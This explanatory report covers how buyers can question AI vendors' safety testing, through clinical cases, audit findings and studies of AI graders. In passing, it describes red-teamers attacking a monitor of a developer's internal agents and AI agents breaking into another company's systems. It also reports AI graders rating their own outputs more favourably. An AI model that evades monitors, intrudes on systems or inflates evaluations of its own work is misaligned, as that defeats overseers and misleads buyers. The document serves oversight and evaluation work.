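# What buyers in healthcare, law and education can require AI vendors to disclose about safety testing

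## What is evaluation provenance, and why do professional buyers ask for it?

Hospitals, law firms, courts, schools and universities buy AI tools that draft medical notes, search case law or check essays. They seldom test these tools themselves, so most of what they know about a tool's safety comes from its vendor. Evaluation provenance is the record of how that safety information was produced: who or what tested the tool, on which version and data, by what method, with what access, and who paid. A buyer can ask the vendor to disclose who or what evaluated the tool, which failure categories the tests covered (such as invented citations or omitted drug allergies), and which failures the vendor already knows about.

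### What "98% accurate" leaves out

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a tool that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge summary, the letter sent to the family doctor about the hospital stay and what should happen next. The salesperson calls it "98% accurate". That could mean that 98 in 100 summaries contained no errors, or that 98 in 100 individual statements were correct. The tool would be much worse in the second case, because if a summary makes twenty statements and errors occur independently, about one summary in three contains at least one error.

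The figure may also not account for anything the tool left out. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a framework for checking AI-written clinical summaries, separates errors of commission, where the text contradicts the record or makes something up, from errors of omission, where something clinically vital is missing. A summary that never mentions the patient's penicillin allergy can contain no errors of commission.

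In April 2025 the University Medical Centre Groningen, a Dutch teaching hospital, ran a test close to this imagined purchase. It tried out a tool for drafting discharge summaries from Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinicians compared 292 of the tool's summaries with the ones physicians had written for the same patients, without knowing which was which. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* that the tool's version scored as well as the physician's or better on correctness in 98.3% of cases, so a salesperson who rounded that to 98% would be roughly accurate.

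In the same study, however, both reviewers said they would trust the summary for routine use in 85.3% of the tool's cases, against 95.5% of the physicians'. The reviewers did not have the full patient record, so they could compare the two versions but could not check either one against the chart. They noticed no hallucinations (output that states as fact something false or unsupported by the source material), but hallucination was not scored separately and they could report it only in free-text comments. Six cases had already dropped out because generation failed. The hospital tested the summaries exactly as the tool produced them, whereas in live use clinicians get an editable draft and have to review it.

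This is still a careful study, and readers can judge how much weight to give the 98.3% because the researchers published these details. A hospital that sees only the percentage on a sales sheet can't make that judgment.

### Dataset, metric, grader

An evaluation needs a dataset (the cases the tool has to handle), a metric (the rule that turns its outputs into a score) and a grader who applies the rule. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 disclosure forms that AI vendors had filled in for US local governments, and checked the performance claims for a dataset and a metric. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the cases it tested.

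When a metric is not a formula, it matters who does the grading. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that a grader, which may be a human or another AI system, must then apply the criterion. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, defines an omission as missing information that was in the reference text and was necessary for safe and effective care, so the omission rate depends largely on who decides what was "necessary". For the same reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires reports to state the graders' qualifications and employers or, if a model did the grading, to name it and say whether anyone checked it against humans. A hospital could ask AI vendors for the same information.

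Tests of AI scribes in Ontario show how much the counting rule can matter. These tools turn a recorded consultation into a medical note, and the provincial purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, tested them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the agency's test results for the 20 vendors it approved. Twelve of the tools recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine fabricated information. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two test recordings, and six did so in both. The omission rate is therefore 85% if one lapse is enough to count, or 30% if a tool must fail on both recordings. A summary by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) gives the 30% figure. It also repeats a caution that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that these products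 change quickly.

Buyers also need to distinguish external validation from third-party evaluation. External validation means testing a tool on data from a different source than the data used to build it, and the vendor may run the test. Third-party evaluation is testing by an organization other than the vendor or the maker of the underlying model, though the vendor may still have paid for it. The Groningen study was both, because the hospital used its own discharges, none of which had been used to develop the tool's instructions, and Epic had no part in the design or analysis.

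Many tests are harder to classify. In Ontario, the agency supplied the recordings and clinicians graded the notes, but the vendors ran their own tools offline and signed a statement that the notes were unedited. The auditor pointed out that a vendor could still have processed a recording several times or altered the result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, with three general models. The researchers do not work for OpenEvidence, but *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company helped plan and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who graded the answers. Either test could defensibly be described as "independently tested", but that description would omit the vendor's involvement.

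A vendor's own test can still be a good one. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) reasonably argues that the company operating a system often has the fullest data on it, and that some evaluations are impossible without that access. The buyer then needs the vendor to be open about its definitions and assumptions, because anyone else is unlikely to have reported results for the same test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered public test results for 5,816 AI models and found that for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported results.

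### From the upstream developer to the patient

Few vendors build their entire product themselves. An upstream developer, such as OpenAI, makes a general model. The vendor turns it into a tool by writing instructions for it, connecting it to the customer's data and sometimes training it further. The buyer purchases the tool, a professional uses it, and the results affect a patient, client or pupil.

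In Groningen, OpenAI made the model, Microsoft's cloud service hosted it, and Epic selected it and wrote the prompt, the standing instructions for writing a summary. The hospital's researchers could not substitute another model, and they could describe the prompt only in outline because the text is Epic's property. Several vendors, in turn, told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not answer questions about training data or a model's internals because the upstream developer does not give them that information.

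One tool may also contain several models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that version 2.1.3 of the medical assistant Doctorina used four OpenAI models for jobs such as questioning the patient, translating and finding references. The study evaluated the complete product, as a buyer would want. But a buyer could not tell from the product's version number alone whether any of the four models had changed since.

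This layering makes it easy for a vendor to pass off a test of the general model as a test of the finished tool. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) calls testing the general model "model-level evaluation", which mostly means benchmarks, and testing the finished tool "product-level evaluation", which covers the model, the interface and the way people work with it. Model-level results are plentiful, but *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that specialised clinical tools rarely undergo independent quantitative testing. A vendor with no results for its own tool can still quote the upstream developer's results for the general model.

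Buyers have good reasons not to accept a base model's safety result in place of one for the adapted model. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on topics such as covert poisoning and overdose, to general models and to versions that others had adapted for medicine. One small general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. A medical version called UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and another medical version to 4.8%. These are small open models facing deliberately risky questions, and another AI model, GPT-5, scored the answers, so the percentages are little guide to errors in discharge summaries. They do show that adaptation can leave a model's safety result nearly unchanged or make it far worse, and a buyer cannot tell which from the base model's score.

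Changes short of retraining matter too. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, placed the same scaffold, meaning the instructions and procedure wrapped around a model, on different leading models. It was meant to help users verify answers. One model rose to the top of the scale and another did not move. Some documentation proposals now build this in: the template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) carries a notice that the safety properties it describes apply only to the specific release tested. (Model cards are short documents on a model's purpose, testing and limits.)

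The clearest commercial example is Workado, a US company that sold a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found 53 percent accuracy, which is close to guessing. According to the complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado had not created, trained or fine-tuned the model inside its product. The complaint also alleged that someone else had trained the model on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado had never checked whether it worked as well on the marketing copy and other plain text its customers submitted. The company settled, so these remain allegations. A buyer would have been right to ask what text the 98 percent figure came from and to test the finished detector.

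### The professional who signs

Doctors who sign discharge summaries, lawyers who file briefs and teachers who give grades are responsible for them, even when an AI tool produced them. Kuehnert and colleagues observe that public servants likewise remain legally and ethically accountable for decisions shaped by opaque tools. Most consumers who get a bad answer from a chatbot have only themselves to protect, but professionals owe a duty to other people, who often do not know that the tool exists. The professionals themselves usually cannot inspect how it works.

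Having professionals check the output, the standard answer to AI mistakes, works much better on some errors than on others. OntarioMD, one of the bodies that advised on the scribe purchase, told doctors to review the notes by hand, though the tools did not make them confirm that they had. After the audit appeared, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that humans are still part of the equation, as CP24 (2026) reported. A doctor may well notice the wrong drug in a note. But to notice that a remark about suicidal thoughts is missing, the doctor has to remember the conversation or go back over it, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. The practical reason to ask vendors about known failures is that a doctor who knew in advance that this scribe tends to drop mental-health details would at least know where to look.

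Some users want someone other than the vendor to verify its claims. In *If AI scribes were the test run* (Healthy Debate, 2026), Toronto family doctors Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff regard independent verification as the most important of the auditor's recommendations. Physicians had received assurances that approved scribes met provincial requirements. But in the scoring behind that approval, note accuracy counted for 4% and a presence in Ontario for 30%, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still be approved.

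### Duty, recommendation or bargain

How hard a buyer can press for disclosure depends on what obliges the vendor to comply. Sometimes the law does, as when the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to produce technical documentation. Buyers may want to check what such a law covers, since a vendor can be required to hold evidence without having to show it to customers. The FTC's final order, for example, protects buyers indirectly by requiring Workado to have and keep competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work.

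Other demands are recommendations. Vendors can ignore a standard such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* without breaking any rule. The Auditor General's advice to Supply Ontario (minimum scores for accuracy, live demonstrations, evidence of bias testing) affects vendors only if Supply Ontario acts on it. Guidance from a large enough customer is harder to ignore. The auditor notes that in April 2025 NHS England directed health service organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. A vendor who wants their business has little choice but to register.

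The buyer has to bargain for everything else, which may include most of what the hospital with the discharge-summary tool wants to know. Mehri and colleagues consider that the Groningen tool is not a medical device under current European rules, because it supports documentation and not diagnosis or treatment. Such a hospital will probably see the vendor's test record only if it asks, and it has the most leverage before it signs, when it can still write the answers into a schedule to the contract. It also has to insist on getting what it asks for. Supply Ontario asked bidders for security documents, such as outside audit reports, or a date by which they would supply them. Eleven of the 20 vendors it approved had sent no third-party audit report or certification, only a declaration that they maintained the necessary paperwork.

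## Do results depend on who ran the tests?

Clinicians in Groningen tested one Epic product and got favorable results. An older Epic product did much worse when outsiders tested it, and researchers have spent five years working out why.

In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and doctors often cannot tell that it has begun. The model uses a statistical formula to give each patient a risk score between 0 and 100, updates the score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when it passes a threshold. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

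### What Epic reported and what Michigan found

Epic itself reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC (also written AUROC) stands for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. It depends on the alert threshold, because lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but also produces more false alarms. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a tool can have a good AUC and still miss nearly everyone with the condition. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested an Epic score for the risk of opioid use disorder or overdose in three health systems and found a good AUC of 0.815. The score had flagged only 185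 of the 2,362 patients who later had one of those outcomes.

The first prominent outside test of the sepsis model came from the University of Michigan's hospital. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) looked back at 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. With the threshold set at a score of 6, the model sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an early warning is meant to help.

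Epic disputed the result. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had skipped the analysis and fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, and had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net". Epic instead described the 183 patients as people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. MedCity News (2021) reported that the company also said customers' administrators can see the full formula and its inputs. Epic also pointed to a study in which University of Colorado Health researchers found the model more accurate than their existing warning score.

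Some of this criticism is fair. The Colorado and Michigan results can both be right, because a model can outperform an older warning score and still perform poorly. But the complaint about the threshold applies only to the alerts and missed cases, and changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76.

### Different patients, or a vendor with a stake?

A gap like this may arise because the outside testers used the tool on different patients or in a different kind of hospital. Or the vendor may have produced an overly favorable result because it has a product to sell.

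Patients and settings affect the results. A later study ran the same version of the model at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. Still, the model's AUC was below Epic's range at all nine hospitals.

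Some drop in performance is normal even when nobody has a commercial interest in the result, because a model always fits its training data a little too well. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) pooled outside tests of AI scores for intensive care. They found that AUC fell by an average of 0.037 on outside data, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. The sepsis model's AUC fell by between 0.13 and 0.20 at Michigan. Intensive care is a different setting, so the comparison is rough, but the sepsis model's drop looks too large to be explained by new patients alone.

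Much of the difference between Epic's results and Michigan's seems to come from measuring different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, made this point in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, adding that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

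The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If sepsis is defined as starting when a doctor treats it, a model that uses treatment data can be scored as predicting a case the doctor has already noticed. A 2024 study tested this by giving the model only data from before any treatment or medical test. Its accuracy was then no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

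Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. The company's tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The old version, run silently on the same patients, scored from 0.65 to 0.84 depending on the health system. Two of the researchers, including Singh, had worked on the critical 2021 study.

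The gap between Epic's results and those of outside evaluators mostly closed, although Epic had as much to gain from a good result as before. Both the model and its definition of sepsis had changed, and the new definition matched the clinical one that the outside evaluators used. I think this would be a good natural experiment if the model and the definition had changed one at a time.

 Since both changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

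When the new version's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours. All four health systems had tuned the model before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs untuned.

Three Boston-area hospitals tested a sepsis prediction model without tuning it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The model, patients and researchers were the same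 in both analyses. An evaluator with no stake in the product could have published either AUC in good faith, so a buyer who learns only that a test was independent still knows little about how well the product performs.

Epic's other models muddy the picture further. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and compared the results with Epic's figures:

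| Epic model | AUC Epic reported | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a set period (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Every outside figure is lower than Epic's, but the gaps may partly reflect differences in the patients studied. The readmission studies include one of cancer patients, one of people receiving antibiotics outside hospital, and one from Switzerland. At three Duke University hospitals, with ordinary inpatients, the AUCs were 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76, close to Epic's own results. The gap for the end-of-life index is harder to explain this way. The index scored 0.71 and 0.73 in cancer patients, but also only 0.82 in a study of 215,731 older adults, well below Epic's 0.89. Outside results for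 the deterioration model almost matched Epic's, though Epic had the same commercial interest in it as in the others.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of these studies tested first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and customise the tools locally. Both points are reasonable, although more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

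To tell whether a gap in results comes from who ran the test or from differences in patients and definitions, the vendor and an outsider would have to score the same patients with the same version of the product and the same definition of the outcome. If they agreed, the earlier gap must have come from the patients or the definition. If an outsider reran the vendor's test at the vendor's own development hospitals and got a lower number, the vendor's testing would be the more likely cause. It would also help to know whether the vendor fixed its definition before seeing any results, and how many hospitals it tried before reporting on three. Most validations only compare a new hospital's result with a figure from the vendor's documentation, which can't show which explanation is right.

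A tool with disappointing test results can still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an independent test at two children's emergency departments, where the tool was less accurate than the vendor had reported. After the departments introduced it, children with sepsis got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths also fell from 6% to 4%, but that difference could be due to chance.

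### How much published evidence is independent?

Epic's models have attracted an unusual number of outside tests, so radiology is a better guide to what a buyer can normally expect. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 AI products with a CE mark, which a company needs to sell a medical device in the EU. They found none for 64 of the products and 237 papers on the other 36. Of those papers, 116 (49%) were independent, meaning the vendor had neither funded nor co-written them.

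In an update, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, the same group (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) found more published evidence, but the share of papers independent of the vendor had not risen. Of the 173 products they counted on the market in March 2023, 66% now had at least one paper. Of the 421 papers they added, 188 (45%) were independent. The drop from 49% could be due to chance.

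*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 36 AI devices that analyse images of the eye and 131 studies of them. Only 50 of the studies (38%) were independent of the manufacturer, and seven devices had no published evidence. Just 27% of the studies reported which version of the model they had tested, so a buyer often couldn't match even an independent result to the product on offer. In digital pathology, *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) found 26 products and few sources of independent evidence. Twenty-four of the products had reached the market through self-certification.

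These are shares of papers rather than products, so a product with twenty papers counts far more than a product with one, and the product a buyer is considering may well have none. The radiology reviewers judged independence from author lists, funding statements and disclosures, which would miss any undisclosed tie. They also didn't check whether the independent studies reported worse results than the others, so their figures show how often vendors were involved in the studies but not how much difference that made.

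### Degrees of independence

"Independent" covers a lot of arrangements. The table sets out what is typical, though any one contract may differ.

| Who runs the test | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | What access they get | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own staff | Vendor | Vendor | Everything | Vendor |
| Contractor the vendor hires | Vendor | Vendor and contractor negotiate | Whatever the contract grants | Often the vendor |
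| Customer that helped build or tune the tool | Customer, sometimes with vendor support | Customer, often with vendor advice | The installed tool and its own records | Customer, within its agreement with the vendor |
| Academic without vendor money | University or research funder | Researchers | Usually only what a customer can see | Researchers |
| Regulator | Taxes or fees | Regulator sets requirements; vendor usually runs the tests | The vendor's submission, sometimes inspections | Regulator, within confidentiality rules |

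Customers can have mixed motives when they test a product they have bought. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study paid for the model, tuned it and relied on it so heavily for patient care that they could not switch off alerts to run a cleaner comparison. They had strong reason to want accurate results, but also some reason to hope that they had bought a good product.

Regulators have no product to sell, but they mostly review what the vendor sends them. Under the EU rules in force when van Leeuwen and colleagues did their survey, vendors certified the lowest-risk devices themselves, and an outside body checked the validation results only for higher-risk classes. Antonissen and colleagues point out that the clinical evidence behind a CE mark is not public. A hospital can therefore tell that a device was certified, but not what evidence supported the decision.

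Several papers from 2026 examine what would make safety testing truly independent. They are mainly about upstream developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but a hospital or law firm should ask a vendor the same questions about money, access and publication.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) criticises current practice, in which the developer either invites an evaluator in or commissions and pays one, and controls the terms in both cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose all financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people moving between auditing and industry observe cooling-off periods. Some of the people making these proposals work for organisations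 that carry out such assessments, so they too have a stake in the outcome.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define the metrics themselves instead of only checking the ones the company picked. The sepsis case is a good argument for this, since the results depended heavily on what counted as sepsis and when it began. They also grade audits into four "assurance levels" by how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Today's best practice reaches only the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

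*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators in a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. The evaluation group METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a safety lab, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. Even on site, they could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

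Charnock and colleagues would let the developer see a report before publication and remove sensitive details, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would keep editorial control and would tell readers if a removed passage mattered to the conclusions. When a vendor presents an "independent" report, a buyer can ask whether the evaluator could have published a bad result. If the vendor could have blocked it, the report may be the one favourable result out of several.

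New laws won't require much independent testing of the AI tools that professional buyers use. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies that check AI tools against set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law doesn't require any developer or user of AI to hire one. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers, and the audits are aimed at catastrophic risks. The Illinois requirement is unlikely to cover a company that sells a note-taking tool to a clinic.

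### What vendors do better

Vendors can start testing long before anyone else. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. The first outside validation across several health systems appeared in February 2026. Until then, these organisations had little evidence beyond Epic's figures and any measurements of their own.

Cost also matters, because someone has to pay for evaluations, which take time, staff and confidential data. Kalkar and colleagues want far more outside verification, but they accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough. In their example, one model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may justify an outside evaluation. Van Leeuwen and colleagues make a similar point about software that takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take by hand. Evidence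 that the measurement is accurate may be enough, and requiring larger clinical studies could simply raise the price.

Results also depend on how the tool is configured, and on this point Epic's 2021 complaint had some merit. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. An outsider who applied one threshold everywhere would have badly misjudged the tool at some sites. Vendors usually know about such issues first. Epic's own testing had shown that the new model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the company advised users to disregard them. With those scores excluded, the outside researchers found that 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan and about 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta met the criteria for sepsis before the model had produced a usable score.

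Neither side would have found this alone. Epic knew about the weakness but not how many of Michigan's patients it would affect, which depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood. A hospital can find this out before it relies on a tool by running the model silently first, as Patel and colleagues recommend. The Boston hospitals did this with the second sepsis model, collecting eleven weeks of predictions that no clinician saw.

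## What should a buyer be told when an AI model did the grading?

A hospital can run a sepsis model silently and score it later against records of which patients developed sepsis. But no record shows whether a discharge summary left out something important, so the summary has to be compared with the chart. Evaluators increasingly use an automated grader, an AI model that scores another model's output, to make that comparison.

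### How an automated grader works

To test the discharge-summary tool this way, the vendor would first collect the test prompts, a few thousand patient records, then run the tool on each record and save the summaries. It would also write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the patient's drug allergies". Software would then send the grading model each summary, the criteria and usually the record, with instructions to judge whether the summary meets each criterion, and combine the verdicts into one score.

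HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The grader answers true or false for each criterion that applies. Each criterion has a weight that the grader doesn't see, and some criteria subtract points (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, OpenAI's o3-mini took an average of 22 seconds to grade a clinical summary, and human evaluators took 600 seconds. At 600 seconds each, 5,000 summaries would take a person more than 800 hours, and few vendors could pay doctors to do that much grading. The model's scores were also about as consistent with the experts' scores as the experts' were with each other.

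### Agreement with doctors and lawyers

OpenAI published physicians' verdicts on some HealthBench answers, so others can check a grader against them. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on open medical models, checked Google's Gemma-4-31B this way on 29,511 judgements, each labelled by two to five physicians. On an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, the grader scored 0.698 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

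A HealthBench score means little unless the vendor names the AI model that graded the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0% with GPT-4.1 as the grader, 59.9% with Gemma and 69.3% with a Qwen model. Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some criteria and stricter on others, so no fixed adjustment converts one grader's score into another's.

In law, studies often report agreement between graders as kappa or alpha, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, lists a US legal research test in which AI graders reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority view of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached only 0.64 with each other. In Korea, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) found that lawyers agreed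 more with each other than with the AI graders. Two groups of lawyers reached an alpha of 0.87, and the GPT and Gemini graders reached 0.62 to 0.74 with them. *AppellateGen* (2026) describes a kappa of 0.452 between its grader and four legal experts as "substantial", but the usual scale classes it as moderate. Buyers should therefore ask for the number instead of relying on a vendor's description of it.

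Graders can also be wrong in either direction. The Gemini grader that Lee and colleagues examined most closely was too lenient, because it accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right one but different. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam higher marks than the examining committee did. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was too strict. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers about statutes, but it marked 62.1% of the answers correct and the humans marked 72.0% correct. (The humans were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers but were not legal specialists.)

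### Errors that graders miss

AI graders do much worse on omissions than on false statements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight grader designs on 500 pairs of medical notes. One note in each pair was sound and the other had a single planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the graders scored the flawed note below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, the range fell to 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Two designs with questions about completeness flagged about 41% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound notes.

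They say this is because a missing fact leaves no text for the grader to check. The grader detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two such methods found only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones. Fox's company, Composo, runs graders commercially, so it had little to gain from such a poor result.

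Other studies also suggest that AI graders judge omissions less reliably than false statements. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reports that graders found most planted false findings but undercounted missing findings when a report had several. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* reports that a grader agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more on accuracy (kappa 0.788) than on completeness (0.436). This matters to anyone buying an AI scribe because missing mental-health details were the most common failure in Ontario's tests. A vendor could truthfully report that its grader found almost no omissions even if the scribe had made many.

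A grader also can't find an error in material it isn't given. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) planted 416 errors, such as tenfold doses and skipped laboratory checks, in correct runs of tasks on a simulated health-record system. Graders that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the runs with errors. When they also saw each action and the data the record system returned, they flagged only about 7% of the correct runs and caught most of the errors.

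An AI model trained for medicine can be a worse grader than a general one. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, did worse than the general model in Ghafouri's test and was the only one of six graders to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. It also did badly in a German hospital's tests, which Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. With one set of instructions, it found only 13% of the errors that clinicians had marked in patient letters. The best grader found 90% but also raised many false alarms.

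### Preference for its own family

Many AI graders favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing rankings of the same answer matters because a model that writes the best answers should rank itself first. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whose ranking was right.

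Graders favored their own answers even in the main test, where the models' names were hidden. Revealing the names shrank the preference slightly. The bias also persisted under strict yes-or-no criteria. Pombal and colleagues used code that either passes a test or fails it, and GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed code about 20 times as often as failed code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was still the most accurate grader in that experiment, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On HealthBench, it raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of graders, and a small Gemma model raised its own by nearly 11. Llama models showed no such preference. In a separate test of instruction-following, a panel of graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

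Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found that OpenAI's models were the most common graders in medical benchmark studies, and many vendors also build on OpenAI's models. If the tool and the grader come from the same model family, a buyer can reasonably ask the vendor to regrade a sample with a model from another developer. Regrading won't remove every bias. In a study by Pakull and colleagues, all six graders favoured AI-written discharge summaries over human ones, and the model that had written the summaries was not the most biased.

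### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to a grader's instructions can change the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In a test of ten questions with 20 trials each, switching prompts reversed the majority verdict on several questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that a program can predict a grader's verdicts better than chance using only the wording of the criterion, not the answer being graded.

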